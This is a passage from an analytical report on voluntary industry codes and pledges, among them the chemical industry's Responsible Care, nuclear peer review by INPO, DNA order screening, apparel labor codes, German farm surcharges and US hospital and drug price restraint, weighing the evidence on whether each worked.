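A forum's members can sign a technical code without changing what they do. To measure a code's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it, usually by comparing them with similar companies that never signed. The American chemical industry is unusually well suited to this comparison because many companies stayed out of its main code, and a federal program, the Toxics Release Inventory, requires both members and non-members to report the toxic chemicals their plants release.

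### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident hurt the whole industry. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Canadian companies launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later considered it as a model for oil companies. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

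The American version had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The codes specified activities to carry out but not results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. No code set a budget. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

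King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted emissions of each chemical by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic kind counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mild kind. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that figure.

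The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and their plants were dirtier than expected for their size and business. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members did not improve faster than non-members in either test.

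The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the ten years. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have drawn regulators' and campaigners' attention to companies outside it. If so, the program did some good that would not show up in a comparison of members with non-members, or would even make the program look worse.

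### Who chooses to join

Companies chose whether to join, and their reasons may also have affected their pollution. This problem, called self-selection, could bias the comparison in either direction. The program would look less effective than it was if companies joined to get advice because their pollution was especially hard to reduce, and more effective than it was if they joined to get credit for cleanups they had already planned.

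Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft gives an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the program's standards then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, and its membership would also cover its Louisiana plant. The New Jersey pressure has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the program is probably the cause.

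Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that joining the code raised toxicity-weighted pollution at a company's plants by 15.9% compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to almost four years of that decline.

The exact figure may be wrong because the method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make cleanup cheaper in Louisiana, which may be untrue of a well-run company. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase only in some versions of the test, but no version showed that members' plants had become cleaner on average.

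King and Lenox argue that a pollution code could increase pollution because membership works like insurance. A company that has signed can tell a court or a journalist that it follows accepted practice, and outsiders cannot easily see whether it does. Once the pressure eases, the company has less reason to spend money on pollution control.

The program seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the program, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show a reduction, but they differ so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

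If both sets of results are right, incentives may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, so advice on preventing one is worth following even if no rival does the same. A company that emits a little more of a legal pollutant bears hardly any of the harm. Members would then have followed the code where doing so benefited them directly and neglected it where they could free ride on others.

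### Outside certification

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced a stricter program in 2002. By that year, laws and regulations covered 75% of the old program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to inspect their headquarters and some of their plants. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

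The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress toward them. They did not set a limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass if it documented its system well.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the most recent independent evaluation, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It tests whether the gap between members' and non-members' emissions changed once certification began. Suppose average emissions fell from 100 tons before 2005 to 80 afterward at members' plants, and from 70 to 50 at other plants (invented figures). Both groups cut 20 tons, so the comparison would show no effect from certification. The study found no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

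Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reached the same result for accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The original program may also have already reduced accidents as much as it was going to.

After the chemical companies brought in third-party auditors, their pollution did not measurably change relative to other companies'. Auditors can only enforce what a code requires, and the companies' code still did not require any particular reduction in pollution. These results raise doubts about a common recommendation. King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation needed outside inspectors and penalties, and King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that more successful programs often use third parties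 to check compliance.

The industry's own figures are more favorable. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have reduced sulfur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% and hazardous air pollutants by 6%. A year earlier, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* showed hazardous air pollutants up 2% since 2017, with 14% more plants reporting them. Neither publication compares members with other companies, so the figures cannot show whether the program made a difference.

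### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Self-regulation has a much better reputation in the nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US company with a license to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

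The oil spill commission described how INPO inspected plants around 2010. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks at the site. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and managers' attitudes. The plant then had to explain how it would fix each problem.

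INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, a similar or slightly larger share a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president met the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately.

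This system got executives' attention. In *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

INPO still rates each plant about every two years, according to the section it wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It now varies the size of some inspection teams with the plant's performance, and it monitors data between visits so it can step in before a plant gets into trouble. If a member doesn't respond, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and then suspend its membership.

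Poor ratings can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor. The insurer covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement power during a long shutdown. Since the utilities insure one another, each has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly. INPO can also help penalize a plant through higher premiums without publishing the plant's grade.

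Secrecy is central to the arrangement. INPO argues that plant workers would be less frank if outsiders could read its reports. But secrecy may also keep people living near the plants from learning about safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private.

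INPO lets each utility decide how to meet its performance standards, but members share the cost of running INPO, which has an annual budget of about $110 million. Each member pays dues based on its number of sites and reactors, and in 2025 the industry expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments. The cost-sharing term seems to have lasted because the dues are easy to calculate and collect. Members also keep data on power markets out of their exchanges and agree not to use INPO's information for competitive advantage.

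### The regulator behind INPO

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its license, but the NRC can do both. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox noted two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, one of which led to a shutdown order.

The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the classic account of this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one serious accident could ruin them all. Rees considered INPO highly successful, but he described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Drawing on his work, King and Lenox argued that the nuclear industry had done better than the chemical industry because it had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could act against a utility that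 ignored its peers. Claims Journal's report attributed INPO's success to executives and private peer review, not to federal authority. These accounts are compatible, since executives may listen more carefully to other utilities when the alternative is action by the NRC.

The NRC has mostly carried out its own inspections, and GAO found no evidence that it was relying on INPO's evaluations instead. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one type of inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The oil spill commission gave two examples of what can happen when officials rely more heavily on self-policing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The agency's chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed." Federal regulators also left toxic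 coal ash to a voluntary plan by electric utilities, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may soon face a test of how much it depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Participants at a February 2026 meeting thought that events over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*.

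### Why INPO's record proves less than it seems to

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since 1979. Unplanned shutdowns are much less common, workers' exposure to radiation is close to its lowest recorded level, and the typical plant is available to produce power more than 93% of the time. But every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study the chemical industry partly for this reason. They pointed out that in more concentrated industries, almost every company tends to adopt a code at the same time.

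After Three Mile Island, the NRC also revised its rules, insurers and research institutes became involved, and utilities gained decades of experience. Utilities had reason to make their plants more reliable anyway, because an idle reactor loses money. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the utilities most of the credit and named three other organizations alongside INPO.

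The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too. If the industry had a 2% chance of a meltdown each year (an invented figure) and INPO did nothing to reduce it, there would still be a 40% chance of going 45 years without one. Smaller events are more informative because they are more common, and the recent record on those is mixed. INPO wants to halve the number of consequential events from the 2021 level by 2030, and acknowledges that this is proving difficult.

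### Two promises to cut emissions

Responsible Care and INPO left members to decide how much to improve. Two other industries promised a measurable result.

In 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, which brings together chipmakers' trade associations, promised to cut emissions of perfluorocarbons by at least 10% by 2010. Chipmakers use these gases to etch circuits and clean equipment, and some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The American, European and Japanese associations measured their cuts from 1995. Those in South Korea and Taiwan, where the industry was growing quickly, used later starting points. By 2010 emissions had fallen by 32%, although the industry was making far more chips.

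In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. New cars sold in the European Union averaged about 186 grams in 1995 and 154 grams in 2008, so the industry achieved roughly 70% of the promised cut.

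The chipmakers had an easier task than the carmakers. Many switched to a cleaning gas that breaks down almost completely during use and can also clean equipment faster. Their customers did not have to change what they bought. The carmakers' average, however, depended on which cars people bought, and buyers were choosing heavier and more powerful ones, which were often more profitable to sell.

The carmakers also made their promise as a group, without a binding target for each company. Suppose a company with 5% of sales makes no effort, and its cars emit 20 grams more than planned. The industry's average rises by only 1 gram, while the company keeps all the money it saves. To divide up the target, the carmakers would have had to settle whether makers of large cars should cut more than makers of small ones. Governments argued over the same question when they later wrote a law.

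That law, which the EU adopted in 2009, gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and fined those that missed it. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams, below the legal target of 130. The real improvement was smaller, because the gap between cars' emissions on the road and in the official laboratory test had grown.

Neither promise had a comparison group. The chipmakers beat their target by so much that it may have required little more than they would have done anyway. The carmakers missed theirs, but they may still have done more than they would have without a promise.

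### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help a customer build a dangerous virus. By 2009 the leading companies agreed that they should screen orders but disagreed about how. In one method, software would compare each order with public databases of genetic sequences, and an expert would examine anything suspicious. Two large companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, with much less need for experts.

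The cheaper proposal drew criticism. In November 2009 a mainly European trade association published a code that required expert review instead. Later that month five companies, including DNA2.0 and Geneart, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a protocol that also required expert review. Members promised to screen customers as well as sequences and to keep records for eight years.

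So competitors chose the more expensive of two technical rules without agreeing on what anyone would spend. Screening software is now cheap, and nonprofit groups offer free tools. Expert time costs more. Suppose the software flags 5% of orders and an expert spends half an hour on each of those, at $80 an hour (invented figures). Expert review then costs an average of $2 an order, which is 0.2% of a $1,000 order but 4% of a $50 one. This share matters more as DNA gets cheaper, and its price has fallen a great deal since 2009. A company outside the consortium can save this money by not screening, and can attract customers who dislike delays and questions.

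A company that passes an inspection of its procedures may still miss a dangerous order. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The disguises made this a hard test, so the result is weak evidence of how the companies handle ordinary orders.

At the start of 2026, American suppliers still had no general legal duty to screen. A 2024 federal policy would have required scientists with government funding to buy from companies that did, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They had not done so by the end of that year. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law to make screening compulsory in the EU, but the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve it.

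### What goes with compliance

| Code | Who took part | Could others see a member's results? | Penalty for one member | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 chemical companies in the 1990s | Emissions yes, effort no | Expulsion, never used | No relative fall in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| INPO | 22 utilities today | Yes, but only in private | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
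| Chipmakers' pledge | Five regional associations | Mostly as group totals | Little | Target beaten |
| Carmakers' pledge | One association | Partly, from data on car sales | None | Target missed |
| DNA screening | Five companies at first | Rarely | Loss of membership | Protocol adopted, effectiveness uncertain |

A small membership helps, but it is not enough on its own, since the carmakers were also few. All five groups faced some threat of regulation, so the threat alone does not explain why some did better. The threat probably works best when a regulator can act against a single company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. The carmakers faced a threat to the whole industry, which gave each company a reason to hope that the others would do the work.

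Published results matter only if someone uses them. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but the association had set no level that would count as failure. INPO grades every nuclear plant and makes the operating company's chief executive answer for the grade. The chipmakers succeeded without strong penalties, probably because their promise cost little to keep. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since INPO has nearly all of them.

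A forum may also be unable to penalize its members itself. King and Lenox observed that antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. INPO avoids much of this problem because an insurer can raise its members' premiums and a government agency can close their plants.

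## Negotiations in which a price or cost term was on the table

Negotiations that covered both technical terms and terms on price or cost are more revealing than a technical code that sets no budget, because the same members accepted some terms and rejected others over the same period. A reader can't tell from such a code whether its members ever discussed a budget.

Negotiations over a price or cost term usually become public because a government took part, an authority ruled on the plan or a participant walked out. The cases here come from that small and unusual group. Like the court rulings, they can help explain why a particular term succeeded or failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often forums agree on one. They also exclude forums where nobody thought price or cost worth raising.

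### Clothing companies and the living wage

In August 1996, after news reports about sweatshops, President Bill Clinton asked clothing and footwear companies to write factory standards with unions and with human rights, consumer and religious groups. The resulting Apparel Industry Partnership had 18 members, including Nike, Reebok, Liz Claiborne and L.L. Bean.

The Journal of Commerce's *Labor Standards To Get Broad Input* (1996) reports that the Justice Department cleared the talks that fall, with safeguards against exchanging competitively sensitive information. The group's lawyer, Letzler (1999), wrote in *Business Review Request for Apparel Industry Partnership* that an antitrust lawyer attended every meeting, that direct competitors such as Nike and Reebok never sat in the same small working group, and that the members did not discuss costs, prices or wage scales.

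Members of the Apparel Industry Partnership announced a code in April 1997. In November 1998 they agreed to set up the Fair Labor Association to enforce it. The association's rules appear in the Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999).

| Subject | What the members agreed |
|---|---|
| Child labor | Nobody under 15 (14 where local law allows), or under the school-leaving age if that is higher |
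| Hours | No compulsory week above 60 hours, or the legal limit if lower, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Wages | The legal minimum or the prevailing industry wage, whichever is higher |
| Outside inspection | 30% of a company's factories in the first two or three years, then about 10% a year |
| Dues | $5,000 to $100,000 a year, depending on the company's revenue |
| Living wage | A request for a government study |

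Several of these terms cost money. The companies accepted dues based on revenue, and they agreed how to share the early cost of inspections, with the association refunding 50% in a company's first year, 45% in its second and 30% in any third. The wage rule was also a cost term, but a mild one, because the prevailing wage is roughly what factories in a country already pay, and only those paying less had to raise wages.

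The unions and some of the other groups wanted a living wage, meaning one that covers a family's basic needs. Letzler's figures for Brazil show why the prevailing and legal minimums might not be enough. The minimum wage there was about $42 a month, while the poverty line for a family of three was about $90. A living wage is also hard to define, because the members would have had to settle how many people one wage should support. A family of three with one earner would need more than twice the minimum wage, but one with two earners would need only $45 from each, about 7% more than the minimum.

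They postponed the question instead. In the charter, they asked the Labor Department to compare wages with basic needs in clothing-producing countries within six months. The association would then consider the implications, "if any", for the code.

The clothing workers' and department store workers' unions rejected the agreement, as did the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Greenhouse (1998) reported in *Two more unions reject agreement* that the Interfaith Center objected to the lack of a living wage. The unions also objected that inspections would be too rare and that companies could manufacture in countries that repress unions. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) endorsed the agreement after a very close vote. Two companies, Warnaco and Karen Kane, had also left because they had decided not to use the code.

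Antitrust law probably wasn't the main obstacle to a living wage. In April 2000 the Department of Justice said it had no current intention of challenging the code, including its terms on wages and hours. No company had to adopt the code, labor was a tiny part of the retail price, and shoppers would gain useful information. Letzler had also argued that the wage rule would not give rivals identical labor costs, because it set a different floor in each country. A living wage could have met most of the same conditions. But the department answered 17 months after the deal, so the companies could not have been sure of its position when they negotiated. The ban on discussing costs also made it hard for them to work out together what a living wage would require.

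Higher wages would have had little effect on shoppers. Letzler cited an estimate that labor made up as little as 0.5% of the US retail price of clothes sewn abroad. At that share, doubling the sewing workers' pay would add about 10 cents to the cost of a $20 shirt. The companies still had reasons to resist. A brand receives only part of the retail price, and the factories it uses often work for other brands. Apart from Nike and Reebok, the members had only small shares of their markets, so most of their competitors would have stayed free to pay less.

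Disagreement over cost therefore decided the outcome, although the law made the discussion harder. The wage and hours terms that survived owed a lot to who took part. According to Letzler, manufacturers "could most easily do without" the most commercially sensitive provisions, which the labor, consumer, human rights and religious groups had insisted on. A forum of companies alone might have left them out.

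The Fair Labor Association added a provision on basic needs to its code in 2011. Employers must still pay at least the legal minimum or the prevailing wage. If that wage doesn't cover workers' basic needs and some discretionary income, employers must work toward one that does, but the code doesn't specify an amount.

### British drinks companies and the price of alcohol

Britain's government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Ministers hoped that voluntary pledges by companies would improve public health faster than regulation. Producers, supermarkets and pub companies in the alcohol network promised to put health information on labels, check young customers' ages, fund an education charity, keep posters away from schools and sell weaker drinks. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *The Public Health Responsibility Deal and the challenge to effective alcohol policy*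 (2019) gives reformulation and labeling as typical measures.

None of the pledges raised prices. Six health organizations, including the British Medical Association, had refused to sign at the start, partly because the deal did not cover price and availability.

A research unit at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used government funding to evaluate the pledges. In *The Public Health Responsibility deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) classified signatory companies' activities by whether the deal had probably prompted them, and judged that most had already been under way or planned. Their companion review, *Are the Public Health Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges likely to improve public health?*, compared the pledges with research on what reduces harm from drinking. Most pledges offered information or tried to raise awareness, which does little by itself to change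 how much people drink.

The evaluators thought a successful voluntary agreement had to go beyond "business as usual" and penalize members that failed to deliver, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The alcohol pledges did neither. The evaluators recommended making alcohol more expensive and less available instead.

The most ambitious pledge was to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by the end of 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. A unit is 10 milliliters of pure alcohol, and a billion units was about 2% of annual sales. The pledge was easier to keep because British beer duty rose with a drink's strength. A brewer that cut a lager from 5% alcohol to 4.8% paid 4% less duty.

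The companies announced the pledge in March 2012, on the day the government announced a plan for a legal minimum price per unit of alcohol. The industry fiercely opposed the minimum price, according to *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ. Under the 50-pence minimum that Scotland later adopted, a three-liter bottle of 7.5% cider, which contains 22.5 units, costs at least £11.25. Shops had previously sold such bottles for a few pounds.

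Competition law would have prevented the companies from agreeing on a minimum price. Tesco, the largest supermarket chain, had said in 2008 that it would lose customers if it raised alcohol prices alone, and that the law barred it from raising them jointly with its rivals. It asked the government to legislate instead. A statutory minimum price would have solved both problems, since it would bind every shop and require no agreement between competitors.

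The reaction to that plan therefore helps test the legal explanation. Much of the industry still fought the measure once the legal obstacle was gone. Tesco and some pub companies supported it, but makers of cheap, strong drinks stood to lose sales. Whisky producers challenged Scotland's law in court for five years, delaying the minimum price until May 2018. The government in London dropped its own plan in 2013.

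*Killer Tactics* (2024), by the health campaign group ASH, claims that the Responsibility Deal allowed alcohol companies to take minimum pricing off the agenda. The timing doesn't fully support this, because the government adopted its plan for a minimum price a year into the deal. But membership did give the companies regular access to officials, and they could present their pledges as an alternative to a minimum price. Competition law prevented the companies from making a joint promise on price. Many of them also opposed a minimum price set by law, because their interests conflicted.

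### Four German plans to pay farmers and workers more

Between 2021 and 2023 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, reviewed several plans for food buyers to pay more to farmers or plantation workers. The same officials applied much the same rules to each plan, so their answers show which features mattered.

They rejected a plan from a group of dairy farmers called Agrardialog Milch. The farmers said milk prices did not cover their costs, and wanted a surcharge based on the average cost of production. To use invented figures, if milk cost an average of 48 cents a liter to produce and dairies paid 42, the surcharge would be 6 cents. If feed became more expensive and the average cost rose to 50 cents, the surcharge would rise to 8. A farm that could produce milk for 40 cents would also receive the surcharge. The National Recovery Administration's cost-based minimum prices had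 the same difficulty.

A plan in the milk sector would have paid farmers a surcharge, made binding by clauses in the contracts between farmers, dairies and retailers. Farmers would not have had to treat their cows better or pollute less to receive it. The Bundeskartellamt's *Surcharges without improved sustainability in the milk sector* objected that the plan would raise prices across the whole industry, so shoppers could not switch to a retailer with cheaper milk. It accepted sustainability as a legitimate aim, but said that wanting higher income was not enough to justify a price agreement.

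In March 2022 the Bundeskartellamt tolerated a different milk surcharge for the first phase of a program called QM+, which ran until 2024 (*Increasing animal welfare in milk production*, 2022). This surcharge was also binding and industry-wide, but farmers received it for meeting animal welfare criteria, and a label identified the products that met them. Both plans fixed part of the price of milk, so a binding surcharge alone cannot explain why the first one failed.

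In a third plan, German retailers and the government's development agency wanted to raise banana plantation workers' pay to a living wage. The retailers agreed on common standards, ways to check wages and a goal of selling more bananas that met the standards. They did not agree on a minimum price or surcharge, and they did not share information about purchase prices, other costs, production volumes or margins. The Bundeskartellamt's *Achieving sustainability in a competitive environment* found no competition concerns with this plan.

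The retailers did set a target for quantity, though each still had to negotiate its own price. By 2025, each member was supposed to buy at least half of its bananas for the German market as living-wage bananas, according to *A recent report underlines Ecuador's leadership in paying living wages*, a 2023 press release.

This made the plan lawful but left a free-rider problem. Suppose a plantation needs another €10,000 a month to pay a living wage, and one supermarket buys a fifth of its bananas (invented figures). If only that supermarket pays its share, €2,000, the workers get a fifth of the increase they need. When the supermarket chain Lidl began paying a surcharge on its own, Fairtrade said workers would be sure of a living wage only if every company paid its proportional share, organic-market.info reported. The retailers' group was still meeting in early 2026, when it marked its fifth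 anniversary with a public discussion in Berlin, according to Fructidor's *Living Wage and sustainability debated in Berlin*.

### An animal welfare payment that became optional

The fourth German plan changed the most. Initiative Tierwohl, an alliance of farmers, meat companies and food retailers, began in 2015 to pay farmers who gave their animals more space and met other conditions above the legal minimum. Retailers had paid €645 million into a common fund by the end of 2020. After that, slaughterhouses paid farmers a standard premium of €5.28 a pig and between 2.75 and 4 cents a kilogram for poultry.

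Germany's four largest food retail groups were the main backers of this explicit price term. A slaughterhouse could not offer a farmer €4 and pass the saving on to shoppers. The Bundeskartellamt tolerated the premium for a transitional period because the scheme was new. In return, it pressed the alliance to label the meat more clearly, so that shoppers who paid for better treatment would know they were getting it.

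By 2023 the Bundeskartellamt was less willing to tolerate the premium. A European rule introduced in December 2021 exempts farming agreements that pursue a sustainability standard above the legal one, but only if any restriction of competition is indispensable to reaching that standard. In *More competition elements to be included in animal welfare initiative "Initiative Tierwohl"* (2023), the authority doubted that the premium still met this test, because the scheme had become well established and competing labels operated without a compulsory payment. The alliance agreed to replace the premium with a non-binding recommendation from 2024.

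| Plan | Did recipients have to meet a higher standard? | Did buyers have to pay a set amount? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrardialog milk surcharge | No | Yes | Rejected |
| QM+ milk surcharge | Yes | Yes | Tolerated until 2024 |
| Living-wage bananas | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Initiative Tierwohl premium | Yes | Yes, until 2024 | Tolerated, then made optional |

The first milk plan failed because it would have made shoppers pay more without offering them anything in return. The banana plan avoided this problem by leaving each retailer's price alone. The two animal welfare plans did offer something in return, but the authority saw a good reason for a fixed payment only until a scheme could survive without one. A price term may therefore be easiest to defend at the start of a scheme, when members most need assurance that their rivals will pay too.

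One compulsory payment remained for a few more years. A pig may pass through three farms: one that keeps sows, one that rears piglets and one that fattens them for slaughter. Slaughterhouses deal only with the fattening farm, so retailers and meat companies kept a separate fund to pay farmers at the earlier stages. Initiative Tierwohl's *Ferkelfonds endet mit dem Jahr 2026* (2026) confirmed that this piglet fund would close on December 31, 2026. From 2027, pork can carry the scheme's seal only if the pig spent its whole life on participating farms. Piglet producers will have to recover their extra costs from the price of their animals, although the alliance will still recommend premiums.

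The scheme survived the end of the compulsory premium for fattened pigs and poultry. In mid-2026 it covered 60% of Germany's fattening pigs and 90% of its poultry, according to Initiative Tierwohl's *Tierwohl Insights* (2026). This suggests the authority was right that a fixed price was no longer essential. But a recommendation from an alliance of the largest buyers may have a strong influence, and the coverage figures don't show whether farmers now receive less than before.

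The law determined the outcome of the first milk surcharge and the animal welfare premium, but it did not stop companies from proposing price terms. In both cases the intended recipients wanted the amount fixed, and in the animal welfare scheme the retailers agreed to pay. The retailers could expect to recover at least some of the cost from shoppers because their main competitors were paying it too.

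### Hospitals that promised to spend less

Companies sometimes offer to restrain prices because they fear that a government will otherwise impose limits. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter proposed a law to limit the growth of American hospitals' revenue to about 9% a year. A senior congressman, Dan Rostenkowski, challenged the hospitals to control costs themselves. That December the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the association of for-profit hospitals launched a program called the Voluntary Effort.

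Hospital spending was growing by 15.6% a year, and the program's sponsors promised to reduce this rate by two percentage points a year, to 13.6% in 1978 and 11.6% in 1979. They also called for no overall increase in the number of hospital beds. State committees reviewed hospitals' progress but could not fine those that spent too much.

In the table, the last column removes general inflation from the growth in spending. All the figures are approximate.

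| Year | Growth in hospital spending | Consumer price inflation | Growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 16% | 6.5% | 9% |
| 1978 | 13% | 7.6% | 5% |
| 1979 | 13% | 11.3% | 2% |
| 1980 | 17% | 13.5% | 3% |
| 1981 | 18% | 10.3% | 7% |

The hospitals met their target in 1978 and missed it in 1979. In November 1979 the House of Representatives rejected Carter's bill, and spending growth jumped the following year. The usual conclusion is that the hospitals restrained themselves only while the threat of legislation lasted.

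Adjusting for inflation makes this less certain. Hospitals paid more for food, fuel and wages in 1980, and their real spending grew only slightly faster than in 1979. The clearer change came in 1981, when inflation fell but hospital spending accelerated. A fading threat could still explain this, since budgets take time to adjust, but the delay makes other causes more plausible. Some of the earlier slowdown wasn't voluntary, because several states had compulsory limits on hospital charges.

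From the start, hospitals had little financial incentive to follow the program. With almost 6,000 community hospitals, a single hospital could exceed its budget without visibly affecting the national total. Many insurers, including the government's Medicare program for older people, paid hospitals according to their costs, so a hospital that spent less received less and kept little of what it saved. Antitrust law did not stop the hospitals from setting a joint target, so the financial cost of complying better explains what happened.

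### Drug makers that offered to cap price rises

American drug companies made a similar offer in 1993, while President Clinton was preparing a plan to reform health care. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, proposed that each member limit its average price increase to the general rate of inflation. The association asked the Justice Department for a business review letter before going ahead.

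The department refused in October 1993. It regarded the plan as an agreement between competitors on price, which is illegal per se even if it only sets a maximum. The Supreme Court had established this in 1982, in a case about Arizona doctors who agreed on the highest fees they would charge insured patients. The Court worried that a maximum price could become the price everyone charged, and that it might discourage new competitors and new services.

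The same could have happened with drugs. If inflation was 3%, a company that had planned to raise its prices by 1% might have felt free to raise them by 3%, expecting its rivals to do the same. The plan also limited only a company's average increase. A company with two drugs that counted equally toward the average could raise the price of one by 12%, cut the other by 6% and still report an average increase of 3%. The cap covered only price increases, so it would not have limited what companies charged for new drugs.

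The law's effect on the outcome is clearer in this case than in any of the others, because the companies asked for permission to make a joint promise and were refused. The refusal affected only the joint promise. Merck had promised in 1990 to keep its own price increases to the rate of inflation, and several other companies had separately made similar promises. Price increases slowed considerably in 1993 and 1994, while Congress debated health reform, so short-term restraint may not have required a joint agreement.

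It's harder to know whether the agreement would have lasted, because the Justice Department's refusal meant it was never tested. Clinton's reform failed in 1994, which removed the main reason for the offer, and the hospitals' experience suggests that some companies would then have broken their promise.

### Britain's agreement with its drug suppliers

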